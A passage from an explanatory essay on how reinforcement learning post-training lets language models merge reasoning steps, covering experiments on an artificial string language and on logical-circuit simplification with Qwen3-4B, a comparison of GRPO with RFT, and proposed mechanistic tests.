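All these experiments began with pretrained models, so any combination the model learned might have been in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by pretraining a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters. Each letter could expand into certain longer strings, and each of those strings could contract back into its letter. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these, arranged in long chains.

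The researchers then used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. They grouped the problems by how many steps the ordinary solution went over this limit. With 1,024 samples per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier groups, the model solved some of them within 16 samples.

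The trained model succeeded by merging steps. It learned to reduce "bae" straight to "a", a step it had never seen in pretraining, and to carry out two separate contractions at once. At first, its successful solutions used mostly single steps. Merged steps became more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps at about 12,500. By the end, most merged steps were repeats of ones the model had found earlier.

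The pretrained model failed partly because the researchers chose problems whose ordinary solutions would not fit in the token limit. Yang's results on unfinished answers suggest that it might have solved some of them with more tokens. But besides cutting unnecessary words, the trained model produced the result of two steps without writing down the result of the first.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with RFT. The reward did not check the intermediate steps, so a solution could reach the right letter despite an invalid step. RFT trains on the whole of every successful solution, including its mistakes. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose n of the G answers in a group succeed, and some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. On average, GRPO makes that kind of step more likely only if

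k⁺ / n > k⁻ / (G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, GRPO discourages it because it is more common among the failures (75%) than the successes (50%), while RFT trains the model to imitate the two successes that contain it. The models trained with RFT invented many shortcuts, but most were invalid. This may also help explain why RFT did so badly on the string functions.

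The steps a model could merge depended on its pretraining. In one comparison, two models saw contractions equally often during pretraining, but the one that saw fewer in a row learned far fewer merged steps. The ability to merge steps therefore developed from chains the model already knew, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds from existing parts.

A merged step in this language is always the same string, so the model might have memorised it. The researchers therefore ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. They disguised the logical operations with arbitrary symbols and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit and rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits in each of four groups of increasing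 difficulty, with 16 samples each. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step.

The trained model applied the merged steps correctly to new variable names, which rules out memorised strings. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly reduced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, a simplification that training had never required. This works because the part in brackets is always false. However, Qwen had probably seen this rule in ordinary notation during pretraining, and reinforcement learning may have helped it recognise the rule when it was written in arbitrary symbols.

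### Is a way of combining skills a new mechanism?

Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does more than reweight complete solutions, because it builds procedures from weakly supported ingredients. This describes their models' outputs well. But the reweighting view is about mechanisms, and a model can write a new sequence of steps using internal mechanisms it already had.

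The string functions show how this could happen. To solve a problem that combines two functions, Llama has to apply the inner function, write down the result and apply the outer function to it. It learned both functions in the first stage, and once it has written the intermediate string, the second step is much like any other problem with one function. Reinforcement learning may only have needed to make the model continue after the first result. By the standard used here, that would let the model solve more problems without adding new structure.

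A merged step is a better candidate for new structure. When a model goes directly from "bae" to "a", it can no longer read the intermediate string from its own text, so the network must produce the answer another way. In the artificial language, the model could have added an entry to an existing store, as it might when learning a fact. In the circuits, the steps worked with different variables, so the model must have learned an operation or gained access to one from pretraining.

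The studies of DELTA, string functions, modular arithmetic and merged steps evaluated the models' final answers or written reasoning, and none traced a circuit before and after training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call selection and improvement "mechanisms", but they use the word for patterns in how a model solves problems, not components inside it.

A behavioral test could remove some of the uncertainty. Researchers could give the first-stage Llama a pair of functions with the first result already written out correctly, and see whether it applies the second. If it does so nearly as often as the trained model, reinforcement learning mainly taught it to continue to the second step. For merged steps, they would need to check whether the intermediate result still appears in the network's internal activity and whether changing it there changes the answer, as Wang, Yue and colleagues did for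 two-step questions in small transformers. If the pretrained model computes the same intermediate result but does not use it, training has connected an existing computation to the answer. If the result appears only after training, the case that reinforcement learning built the computation is stronger.
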